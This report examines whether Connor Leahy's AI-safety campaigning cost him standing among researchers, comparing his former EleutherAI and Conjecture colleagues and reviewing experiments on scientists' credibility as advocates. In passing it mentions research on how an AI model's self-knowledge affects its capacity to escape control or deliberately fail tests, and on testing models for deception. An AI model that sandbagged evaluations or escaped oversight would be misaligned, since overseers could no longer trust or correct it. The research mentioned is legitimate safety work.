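The labels don't move steadily from researcher to activist. Fortune still called Leahy a researcher a year after the pause letter, and Modern CTO did so after he had closed his research company. None of the eight outlets used "activist" in these descriptions, though it would have been accurate by 2026.

These labels do not show that machine-learning researchers still saw Leahy as one of them. An editor picks a label to tell readers why they should care about a story. "AI researcher" lends authority to a warning, "tech boss" makes a complaint about the British government's AI summit read as criticism from inside the industry, and "doomer" attracts readers by promising conflict. Because technical and business titles are useful in this way, the press could go on using them long after Leahy's peers had stopped seeing him as a researcher. Hosts also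 copy biographies from one another or from the guest, so ten identical descriptions may all come from one source.

"Whistleblower" is the wrong word for Leahy. It normally means an insider who exposes wrongdoing, but he was discussing an incident that OpenAI had itself disclosed, and he has never worked there. Parliaments use the blander term "witness" for everyone who testifies, as Leahy did before a committee of Canada's House of Commons.

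The host of Modern CTO invited Leahy after seeing a clip in which he talked about falling birth rates. Leahy told him that he was no expert on fertility and that his expertise was in AI and its risks, a claim he no longer supports with new research in his present job. The host was mostly interested in why Leahy's friends had no children, so he had no reason to examine Leahy's claim to expertise in AI.

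### Who signed what

Joint statements at least record choices researchers made under their own names. Jack Clark described the latest of the four relevant here, *Pacing the Frontier*, in *Import AI 467*. Clark was OpenAI's policy director when he talked to Leahy about GPT-2 in 2019, and he later co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Some of the signatories |
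|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Stuart Russell, John Hopfield, Musk, Leahy |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | The risk of extinction treated as a global priority, with no particular measure | Hinton, Bengio, Leahy, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
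| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | American support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development | About 1,337 laboratory employees, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence |

Leahy signed the pause letter alongside distinguished scientists, including Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Hopfield, who invented a famous type of neural network. But more than 30,000 people signed, and most of them probably knew very few of the others. Musk also signed and announced his own AI company a few months later, so a signature was weak evidence even of the signatory's own plans.

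The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but committed nobody to slowing down. Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, as did Leahy, who by then was publicly attacking companies like theirs. His campaigning evidently did not deter them from signing.

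This pattern depends much more on what a letter proposed than on who else signed it. Heads of AI laboratories were willing to say that AI might cause extinction, but not that they should stop training it. Their jobs are enough to explain this, without assuming that they disliked campaigners.

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and later told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google publicly while he worked there. Some researchers objected to the letter for reasons unrelated to defending the laboratories. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, thought it sensationalist and complained that it drew attention away from present problems and towards a science-fiction scenario.

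The October 2025 statement called for much more than the 2023 texts, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it. The Future of Life Institute organised both this statement and the pause letter. Accepting a campaign group's invitation is more deliberate than appearing on a long list with a particular campaigner, so their signatures are fair evidence that eminent researchers did not consider campaigning for a prohibition disreputable in itself. The signatures don't show what the three thought of the other signatories' technical knowledge, and those signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

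The weakness of a shared signature can be put in numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the researchers who respect Leahy's judgement would sign a given statement, and 28 per cent of those who don't. If a researcher was equally likely to belong to either group beforehand, a signature raises the probability that she respects him from 50 per cent to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.28) ≈ 52 per cent

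Her decision depends almost entirely on the wording, so it is very weak evidence about Leahy. A refusal to sign from a researcher who agreed with the text but objected to Leahy being on the list would be much better evidence.

The 2026 statement is different because its signatories worked for the laboratories. Clark reports that they included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to set a common pace.

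This counts against LeCun's claim, although not all of these employees build models, they may be a small minority of their companies' staff, and their language is calmer than Leahy's. Well over a thousand people at companies that build the most advanced AI have publicly expressed a fear of losing control, so that fear is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding among outsiders.

Leahy had made a similar argument to Hotz three years earlier. He called coordination a technology that people could improve, and wanted a pause of a few years to learn more about the systems they were building. The laboratory employees wanted only the means to slow down if necessary, and did not propose using them yet, whereas Leahy now wants superintelligence outlawed. There is no sign that they got the idea from him, since the problem of rivals who would lose out by stopping alone is much older than either argument.

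The overlap offers a way to look for lost trust. A researcher who signed in 2026 but called the same warning alarmism when Leahy gave it would be discounting the speaker. Objecting only to his proposed ban would be an ordinary policy disagreement.

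## Colleagues who started from the same place and took other paths

Nobody can know how researchers would regard Leahy if he had stayed in research, but several of his closest colleagues did stay. Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI with him, Stella Biderman later took over as its leader, and Lee Sharkey worked for him at Conjecture. Nora Belrose heads interpretability research at EleutherAI and has argued publicly against a pause. All five were still doing or directing technical research in 2026.

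### Research since 2023

Black's early career matches Leahy's most closely, because he also co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture. He signed the 2022 retrospective in which Conjecture's founders admitted that most of their work had not advanced alignment, and Omega's criticism of that work applied to him as much as to Leahy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists him as a research engineer. *Sid Black*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes his job as building tests of how far AI agents can act on their own.

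Some of Black's recent work resembles Conjecture's. His LessWrong page lists a software tool for reading and steering a language model's internal activity, which ran 8 to 44 times as fast as existing tools on a single graphics chip. Another project examined how a model's knowledge of its own abilities affects its capacity to escape control or fail a test on purpose.

Founding Conjecture evidently did not shut Black out of technical work. But he was the lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, and Leahy had only a small part in it, so Black would have been the stronger candidate for a research job even if neither man had ever mentioned a pause in AI development.

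Sharkey went on to co-found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The sparse autoencoders he worked on at Conjecture split up a network's activity. His newer method, parameter decomposition, splits up the network's parameters instead. If θ is the full set of parameters, the method looks for components that add up to it,

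θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

with each component as simple as possible and only a few of them needed for any one input. Suppose a network answers a question about France just as well when a researcher removes all but three of its components. Those three presumably contain whatever the network uses to answer it. Sharkey posted papers on the method in January and June 2025, and one on interpreting the parameters of language models in May 2026.

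*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what researchers in the field did not yet know how to do. The peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI. Writing on LessWrong as leogao, he has explained his team's paper on circuit sparsity. A sparse autoencoder can find recognisable features in an ordinary network, but so many of them influence one another that it is still hard to trace how the network gets from question to answer. Gao's team trained new models in which most of the connections are zero, and the few that remain form circuits simple enough for a person to follow. Such models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones. Gao considered an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much pessimistic, because the team had not tried hard to be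 efficient.

Biderman's recent work mostly aims to give other researchers better data and tests. In 2025 she announced the Common Pile for EleutherAI, and a coalition on evaluating AI models that EleutherAI had founded with the company Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. Mozilla also lists her work on a guide to building open datasets, which drew on the experience of 30 specialists.

Black, Gao, Sharkey and Belrose have all done interpretability research since leaving or joining these organisations, and Conjecture worked in the same field. So the greater success of some branches of machine learning can't explain much of the difference between their careers and Leahy's.

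### Taking sides without leaving research

Gao has taken a public position close to Leahy's. *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*, a news summary from Particle.news, named him as an OpenAI employee who signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition. The call asked governments to forbid what his employer was trying to build. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, soon counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Nine months later Gao was still on OpenAI's technical staff, according to a copy of another statement's signatories that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

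In the comments on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one commenter who opposed both a ban and a pause still supported "Leo speaking his mind", presumably meaning Gao. The commenter thought OpenAI and other laboratories should have a culture in which employees feel free to speak their minds.

Others in the discussion disagreed about the consequences of speaking out. One, who worked at Google DeepMind, expected that a prominent call for a ban would annoy colleagues and reduce the commenter's influence inside the company. An employee who kept making such remarks on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might be fired for continuing against instructions. Another commenter, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, thought a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be much better than the present course, though a controlled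 slowdown might be better still. This person regularly said so inside the company and had not suffered much for it, but did not expect the same elsewhere.

The Google DeepMind employee was worried about bad publicity for their employer. A company can punish a researcher for causing it while still thinking just as highly of the person's experiments, so a lost interview or even a lost job would not show that the researcher had been reclassified. Many employees seem to see some risk. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July 2026, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, although the statement did not yet call for a slowdown. Some may just have wanted privacy.

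Belrose, by contrast, argued on the EA Forum in September 2023 that a pause would probably backfire. She wrote that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on real systems, and that a pause would deprive them of better ones to study. She also expected less careful developers to carry on in countries that did not enforce the pause.

Nora Belrose kept publishing, and in 2023 she was the first author of papers on two interpretability methods. The "tuned lens" estimates what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. LEACE removes a chosen concept, such as gender, from a network's internal activity while changing everything else as little as possible. She has also released sparse autoencoders for other researchers to download, according to Hugging Face's *Nora Belrose*, and EleutherAI's *Staff* lists her as head of interpretability.

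Belrose took a prominent position on the pause without any visible harm to her research career. Her case would be more informative if her opinion had been unwelcome where she worked, but EleutherAI exists to train and release models, so arguing against a pause was unlikely to upset many people there.

Biderman has lobbied too. In autumn 2023, she asked a forum of US senators for more public money and computing time for open research, in a statement titled *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but argued that keeping models closed hides their dangers from the researchers who could study them. She wrote that no American university had yet trained a language model with 20 billion parameters, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Her statement linked to both of Belrose's papers.

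She also told the senators about Minerva, a mathematical model that Google had built and kept private. Biderman was an invited speaker at workshops on AI and mathematics held by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. When she mentioned there that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics came up to thank her. She was offering them something they could use, whereas Leahy asks politicians for a law that would close off a line of research. Both are advocates, but researchers have obvious reasons to prefer her campaign to his.

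### Advocacy or absence from research

The table sets the five beside Leahy and Alfour, whose technical reputation began with Conjecture.

| Person | Early technical work | Output since 2023 | Public position | Signs of present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Copy of GPT-2; part of the code for the Pile | Cognitive emulation; *The Compendium*; campaigning | For a ban on superintelligence | Debates on a technical podcast; most other invitations political |
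| Alfour | No known models before Conjecture | Cognitive emulation; *The Compendium* | Warns of extinction; wants others to speak out | Little public evidence |
| Black | Lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B | Interpretability tools; tests of AI agents | None widely known | Research post at AISI |
| Gao | Led the Pile | Circuit sparsity | For a conditional prohibition | Research post at OpenAI |
| Biderman | Lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B | Open datasets; evaluation; interpretability | For open research | Directs EleutherAI; spoke at National Academies workshops |
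| Sharkey | Sparse autoencoders at Conjecture | Parameter decomposition; survey of the field | None widely known | Leads research at Goodfire; led a survey with 28 co-authors |
| Belrose | Interpretability at EleutherAI | Concept erasure; sparse autoencoders | Against a pause | Heads interpretability at EleutherAI |

Leahy has the fewest recent signs of technical standing of anyone who helped build EleutherAI's models. Researchers may hold his campaigning against him, or they may simply offer research posts and technical invitations to people who do research, which he no longer does. Counting papers won't distinguish these explanations, because people who leave research stop writing papers whatever their former colleagues think of them. Jobs and invitations are somewhat better evidence because other people decide on them.

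Gao's career suggests that a researcher's views on AI risk don't damage his credibility on their own. He shares Leahy's starting point and much of his view of superintelligence, and he still has a research job at a leading laboratory. But Gao signed a statement, while Leahy has spent years on television and in parliaments accusing companies like Gao's of recklessness, which researchers might find harder to forgive.

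Max Tegmark, one of Sharkey's co-authors, is a better test because he has campaigned more heavily and kept up his research. He is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Less than two years after the letter, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose work it would have interrupted, co-authored a technical paper with him.

Twenty-nine people wrote that paper, and some of them may hardly have dealt with Tegmark, but anyone who thought campaigning had ruined him as a scientist could have objected or left. His case suggests that researchers will keep working with a prominent campaigner who still does research. It also shows how much easier it is for a professor to combine the two, since his university pays him whether or not he campaigns, while Leahy had to find an organisation that would pay him to do one or the other.

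Advocacy can cause absence from research, so the two are not entirely separate explanations. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he thought the company and OpenAI were racing towards AI that would be very hard to control. He accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon but did not announce that he was leaving. If Coxon publishes nothing for three years and the invitations stop, the immediate reason will be his lack of papers, even though he left because of his views on the race.

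The comparison also includes no one who left research quietly. A founder of EleutherAI who had left in 2023 to run an ordinary software company would show how fast standing fades without campaigning. If researchers still invited that person to technical workshops, Leahy's absence from research could explain little of any standing he has lost, but if they had forgotten the person, it could explain most of it.

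For now, absence from research looks like the better explanation for most of the gap. It explains Leahy's lack of technical appointments without assuming hostility, and it fits Gao, Belrose and Tegmark, who all took public positions and kept doing research. The campaigning may also have hurt his credibility, especially among people who find his manner embarrassing.

### How much seven careers can show

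Leahy and Alfour are the two strongest campaigners for a ban among the seven, and they have also done the least research recently. Suppose a reader decides that they have the least technical standing today. There are 21 ways to choose two people from seven, so if standing had nothing to do with campaigning, the two strongest campaigners would rank lowest about 5 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies to research, so it can't show whether campaigning or doing less research explains the ranking.

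The probability is also misleading because these people chose their careers rather than being assigned to them at random, and people with good research prospects have more reason to stay in research. Black and Gao had done more of the engineering at EleutherAI than Leahy, who had already gone into management. So part of today's difference in standing probably existed in 2022.

The five who stayed are also unusually successful. EleutherAI and Conjecture had many other contributors, some of whom have surely become obscure without ever campaigning. Leaving them out makes a quiet career in research look safer than it is.

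Gao has made a related point about his own informal surveys of people at a machine-learning conference, whom he asks whether they know what the letters AGI stand for. To be 80 per cent sure of noticing a rise of ten percentage points from one year to the next, he wrote, he would need about 400 people in each year. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

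where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. For 50 and 60 per cent, n is 384. The same formula applies to careers. If 60 per cent of model builders who stayed quiet still received technical invitations, and 50 per cent of those who campaigned, it would take 384 of each to notice. There are not 384 Leahys. An enormous effect, from 80 per cent down to 20, would need about seven in each group, although the formula is only rough for numbers that small. With two people in one group and five in the other, the comparison could miss even that.

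Campaigning may also have hurt the credibility of colleagues who did not campaign. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that critics have used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. He declined to sign the letter but welcomed it at the time, and now thinks he was wrong to welcome it. If he is right, safety researchers such as Black and Sharkey may have lost some credibility because of other people's advocacy, and comparing Leahy with them would then understate the damage done by campaigning.

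These careers are most useful as counterexamples to simple rules. Researchers do not automatically lose their technical jobs for wanting superintelligence prohibited, since Gao kept his. An association with Leahy or Conjecture also did not end the research careers of Black and Sharkey. There are too few cases to show how large any average penalty might be.

### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio campaign with far larger scientific records than anyone at EleutherAI had. Both signed the call for a prohibition, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* listed "the two most cited scientists of all time" among the signatories, most likely Hinton and Bengio.

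Hinton's warnings have not stopped him from receiving credit for past work. In October 2024, about 17 months after he left Google and began to speak out, he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had signed the pause letter. The prize is no evidence that anyone trusted either man's forecasts, because it rewarded research on neural networks from decades earlier and the Nobel committee is not a panel of machine-learning researchers.

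Hinton is in his late seventies and has been much better known since 2023 for his warnings than for new research, yet people still introduce him as a pioneer of the field. A scientist with a record as large as his can evidently stop publishing and keep a good deal of standing. Bengio's case doesn't test this, because he founded a laboratory, LawZero, to work on safer designs for AI.

People who respect Hinton and Bengio's research don't necessarily trust what they now say about AI risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, presumably respects their research, but he has called the idea of an existential threat preposterous. His own record is comparable, so he has no need to defer to theirs. A young researcher might give Hinton's opinion more weight. Even so, the commenter from Google DeepMind doubted that a few more safety researchers calling for a stop would change much, since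 Hinton had already said such things and the heads of the laboratories had not joined in.

A scientific record ought to add more credibility to some claims than to others. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to get an AI that was more capable than people to behave morally, or even as its developers intended. He would probably have heard of a good method if one existed, so his word is evidence for that claim. His research gives him much less of an advantage in predicting whether governments and companies would find a solution in time, or what a superintelligence would do if they didn't.

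Eliezer Yudkowsky has no record of building large models. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and spent two decades writing about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban. LeCun's remark about "professional scaremongers" encourages critics to dismiss him as someone who has never trained a model, but they can't accuse him of abandoning a research career in machine learning.

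Some researchers take his arguments seriously anyway. The commenter who had defended Leo's right to speak was planning to review Yudkowsky and Soares's book and explain what was wrong with its proposals. People don't usually go to that trouble over a writer they don't take seriously. Evidently someone can get a hearing without having built models, and Hinton and Bengio, who did build them, have not won agreement on the strength of that record.

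Leahy's technical record lies between Hinton's and Yudkowsky's. It is large enough that people introduce him as someone who has built language models, but too small, and shared with too many others, to sustain his standing for decades as Hinton's has. A listener who discounts it entirely can still judge his arguments as they would judge Yudkowsky's. That would hurt his credibility most on claims that depend on inside knowledge of how the models work, where his experience is also becoming more dated each year.

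## Experiments, interviews and surveys on scientists who advocate

Experiments can isolate the effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility, which comparisons of careers can't do. The experimenter invents a scientist, writes versions of his profile that differ only in what he advocates, and randomly assigns readers to a version. If readers of one version trust him less, the cause is either the advocacy or chance. Most of these experiments concern climate scientists, and most of the readers are members of the public, whereas the open question about Leahy is what his peers think.

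### How the public judges an advocating scientist

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post promoting his interview with the press. IFLScience reported that some participants read that he was a climate scientist and others that he was chief meteorologist at a local television station.

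PsyPost lists six versions of the post. In the first four, Wilson mentioned a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, weighed up several policies, or called for action without specifying any. In the last two, he asked for either limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations or more nuclear power stations.

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos. The coal post was just as specific and did not lower it, so readers were probably reacting to nuclear power rather than to a scientist recommending a policy. One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so an advocate can meet hostility that his advocacy did not cause.

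Kotcher concluded in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain kinds of advocacy. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the study but warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light", according to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). His caution was reasonable because participants saw only a post about an interview, and the experiment did not cover rallies, civil disobedience or party politics.

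It could also have missed a small effect. The sample-size formula for percentages, which showed how little seven careers can prove, has a simpler counterpart for average ratings:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where n is again the number of people in each group, and d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). If Kotcher's participants were evenly divided, about 206 people read each post, which gives a d of 0.28. A loss half that size would probably have gone unnoticed.

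Some of the same researchers then tested whether the choice of policy matters more than the act of advocating. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by a Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version of each extract only described the danger. Another added a mild policy, such as signs about hand-washing, and a third added a contested one, such as compulsory annual flu shots. Participants rated Wilson on nine traits, including expertise, honesty and concern for society, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 8.

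The table shows the change in that score compared with the version that only described the danger. An asterisk marks a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

| Topic | Mild policy | Contested policy | How controversial readers found the contested policy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.25 |
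| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.20 |

Advocacy clearly lowered Wilson's credibility in only one of eight cases, and raised it in three. The loss over flu shots was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Among the four contested policies, the more controversial the proposal, the worse Wilson did. That exact order would occur by chance only once in 24 times. The pattern did not hold for the mild policies, where Wilson gained most from proposing tax rebates for solar panels, the policy readers found most controversial in that group. Beall and colleagues thought the particular proposal mattered more than how controversial it was. They suggested that compulsory flu shots did badly because they would affect every reader, whereas few people own land where a limit on coastal building would apply.

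*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler kind of advocacy in a Dutch experiment. The 996 participants read a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants, which is among the least contentious topics in environmental policy. In the advocating version, he told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. His average credibility was slightly higher in that version, by at most about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Readers who worried little about climate change tended to react less favourably.

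The Dutch professor gained most on sensitivity, and his ratings for competence hardly changed. Averaging such ratings can hide a loss that would matter a great deal to a researcher. If a campaigner lost 0.6 points each on expertise, intelligence and competence, and gained 0.6 on each of three traits related to caring about society, his average over nine traits would stay the same, but readers would think he was kinder and knew less. He might have lost standing, as this report uses the term, while the experiment recorded no loss of credibility.

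### Why perceived motive matters

Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. They could then estimate how much of the change in his credibility passed through each perceived motive, using

indirect effect = a × b

where a is the effect of the policy on belief in the motive, and b is the change in credibility that goes with each extra point of that belief. Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered the belief that Wilson wanted to serve the public by 0.37 points. Each point of that belief was worth 0.41 points of credibility. The product is −0.15, or about 40 per cent of the total loss of 0.38. The six motives in the study together accounted for a little over half of it.

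Readers recognised that Wilson was trying to persuade them whenever he proposed a policy, but this did not hurt his credibility. On flu and climate change, readers who saw this intent rated him slightly more credible. Those who suspected him of promoting himself rated him less credible on all four topics. So a scientist can apparently be open about wanting to change people's minds, provided they think he is doing it for their benefit.

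Beall and colleagues assigned the policies at random but not the motives, which weakens the analysis. A reader who hates compulsory vaccination may first think less of Wilson and then decide that he can't care about the public. In that case, the low opinion of Wilson caused the suspicion about his motives, and a campaigner would gain little by explaining his motives better.

An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, varied what readers believed about climate scientists' motives. Readers trusted a persuasive message less if they had been led to think that climate scientists aim to inform people than if they had been led to expect persuasion. If the same is true of Leahy, he could lose less trust by openly moving to a campaign group than by campaigning while people still took him for a neutral researcher.

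Several complaints about Leahy concerned his motives. Verdon accused him of grandstanding, and Omega's unnamed sources alleged that he told funders what they wanted to hear. Researchers may also interpret his change of job in opposite ways. A sympathetic researcher may think he gave up running an AI company to warn people about AI, and Beall and colleagues note that people trust a speaker more when he seems to act against his own interest. An unsympathetic researcher may reply that the company was closing anyway and that a campaign group now pays him.

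### Activism, arrest and party politics

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) distinguish advocacy, in which scientists recommend policies through conventional channels, from activism, meaning public action such as protests or campaigns for political change. Leahy's work for ControlAI has elements of both, since he briefs lawmakers and campaigns in the media.

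In the first of two experiments, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists. One belonged to activist groups, went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and interviews as a "neutral expert". Participants rated the activist 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the other scientist 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

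The second experiment, with 636 Americans, compared a scientist who organised street protests and had been arrested for trying to block a goods train with a colleague who taught and ran a lecture series. Participants rated the activist's expertise at 5.42 out of 7 and the colleague's at 6.24, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. Their confidence in the findings was 6.71 out of 10 for the activist and 8.15 for the colleague, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. Even trust in other scientists in the same field dropped a little, from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7.

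If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competence rating of the non-activist would be higher than one of the activist about 54 per cent of the time in the first experiment, close to the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. For expertise in the second experiment, the figure would be about 67 per cent.

Activism may harm a scientist's credibility somewhat less than these figures suggest, because the comparison profiles were flattering. The lecturer in the second experiment patiently answered students' questions with evidence-based information, so part of the gap could reflect participants' approval of good teaching. Participants also read about both scientists one after the other, which encourages them to look for a contrast. However, Thürmer and colleagues included a scientist who did no activism, and they point out that some earlier experiments compared only different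 forms of public engagement. Those experiments could not have detected a loss of credibility common to all those forms.

Among readers who did not call themselves activists, confidence in the arrested scientist's findings was 1.81 points lower than in the lecturer's. Among those who did, it was also lower, but by only 0.78 points.

Scientists can lose even more credibility when they signal party politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented academics who varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university. Each had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled a political position. Respondents rated a moderate Democrat 7 per cent less credible than a neutral scientist, a moderate Republican 9 per cent less, a strong Democrat 11 per cent less and a strong Republican 39 per cent less. A second sample of 2,000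 people gave nearly the same results.

Much of this was partisan dislike. Democratic-leaning respondents rated the strong Republican 60 per cent less credible than the neutral scientist, while Republican-leaning ones rated the moderate Republican 3 per cent more credible. When Alabrese and colleagues ran a shorter version with 135 journalists, most of them liberal, the journalists rated the strong Republican 33 per cent less credible. They rated the strong Democrat only 5 per cent less credible, which could have been chance.

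Academics whose discipline matched the subject of their tweet were no more credible than the others, so speaking within one's own field did not seem to help. But the researchers chose the tweets to signal a party affiliation, so these penalties don't directly apply to someone who wants superintelligence banned. That cause is not yet clearly tied to one party in the United States. Sanders sponsors the bill, but Bannon signed the October 2025 statement. If a ban became a recognisably left-wing demand, Leahy might face a partisan penalty even if his message stayed the same.

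### What scientists think of colleagues who advocate

All these raters were outsiders to the scientist's field, but scientists worry at least as much about how their peers will judge them. Kotcher, who had worked for four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that scientific institutions exert "a lot of normative pressure" against anything resembling advocacy, though his experiment did not measure that pressure.

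Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain, 41 of whom were natural scientists and the rest specialists in communicating climate science. The experts' main fear was losing the trust of other scientists, because peers decide whose research counts as sound. One interviewee said that a scientist needs the community's support to succeed, at least early on.

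Some interviewees described their own experiences. One said a senior researcher had publicly accused the interviewee and some colleagues, without naming them, of seeking exposure and fame and not knowing what they were talking about. The accusation combined suspicion of their motives with a denial of their competence, much as reclassification would. Many of the younger scientists wanted to advocate more but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they had established a reputation for sound research.

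The interviewees also disagreed about how to judge the science of someone who advocates. One thought that an advocate loses objectivity but can still do valid work. Others suspected that scientists sometimes call a colleague biased because they dislike the implications of the colleague's findings. Another worry was that scientists might speak outside their expertise, since an audience can't easily tell where it ends. One scientist had also been accused of helping the other side by staying quiet.

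These accounts of fear and particular incidents can't show how often colleagues actually think less of an advocate. Messling and colleagues conducted the interviews in 2018 and found some participants through others, so people with strong views may be over-represented. But the interviews make it fairly clear that scientists believe their peers can punish advocacy, and that this belief alone can keep people quiet.

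Scientists may overestimate how much trust they lose by expressing political opinions. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists that the public gave politically silent scientists 7.2 out of 10 for trust, and asked them to guess the score for scientists who express political opinions on social media. The average guess was about 5, a loss of 30 per cent. The measured loss was 16.6 per cent, roughly the average of the four penalties above. Without the strong Republican, that average would be 9 per cent. Most of the scientists surveyed thought it acceptable to express political opinions about one's own field but not about other subjects.

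However, they were guessing what the public thinks. *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements* (Armstrong and Adamson, 2021) is the closest thing to an experiment on what scientists think of a colleague who advocates. Armstrong and Adamson sent 1,465 environmental scientists at British universities a survey with an invented interview in which a climate scientist mixed findings with policy advocacy, and 91 completed it. Everyone read the same words, but the interviewee's name and photograph were randomly assigned from those of two men and two women.

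Participants typically rated credibility at 8 out of 10 (9 when women rated women), competence at 8, and impartiality at only about 5. So these scientists could regard a colleague as both competent and partial. Male participants also rated the female scientists as more dramatic and more biased than female participants did, which suggests that the reputational harm from speaking out may depend on who is speaking.

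The study tested the effect of gender, so every version contained advocacy. Without a version that left it out, we can't tell whether 8 out of 10 is high or low. The same scientist might have scored 9 for a purely factual interview. Only 6 per cent of those invited took part, and people who find advocacy distasteful may have ignored an email that said the survey was about it. The ratings do count against the idea that environmental scientists in general treat a colleague who advocates as a fool.

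### The evidence from machine learning

No one has published an experiment like this on machine-learning researchers. The closest is a small pilot study from 2022, before the pause letter, called *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Vael Gates and Collin Burns had 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences read several introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred texts written for a machine-learning audience, which were usually by machine-learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical.

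The readers may have preferred the texts by machine-learning researchers because of who wrote them, or because those texts made concrete arguments about systems the readers knew. The result doesn't show which, because the texts differed in content as well as authorship. Gates and Burns were looking for good reading material, so the distinction hardly mattered for their purpose. If authorship was the reason, that would be bad news for a full-time campaigner. The distinction therefore matters a lot for Leahy, who could still write a technical argument but wouldn't become a current researcher by doing so.

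Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask when they expect powerful AI and how dangerous it might be. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether researchers trust a colleague less for campaigning, or would still invite that colleague to review a paper. Answers about danger can't be used to infer this, because a researcher can think extinction quite likely and still find the people who campaign about it embarrassing.

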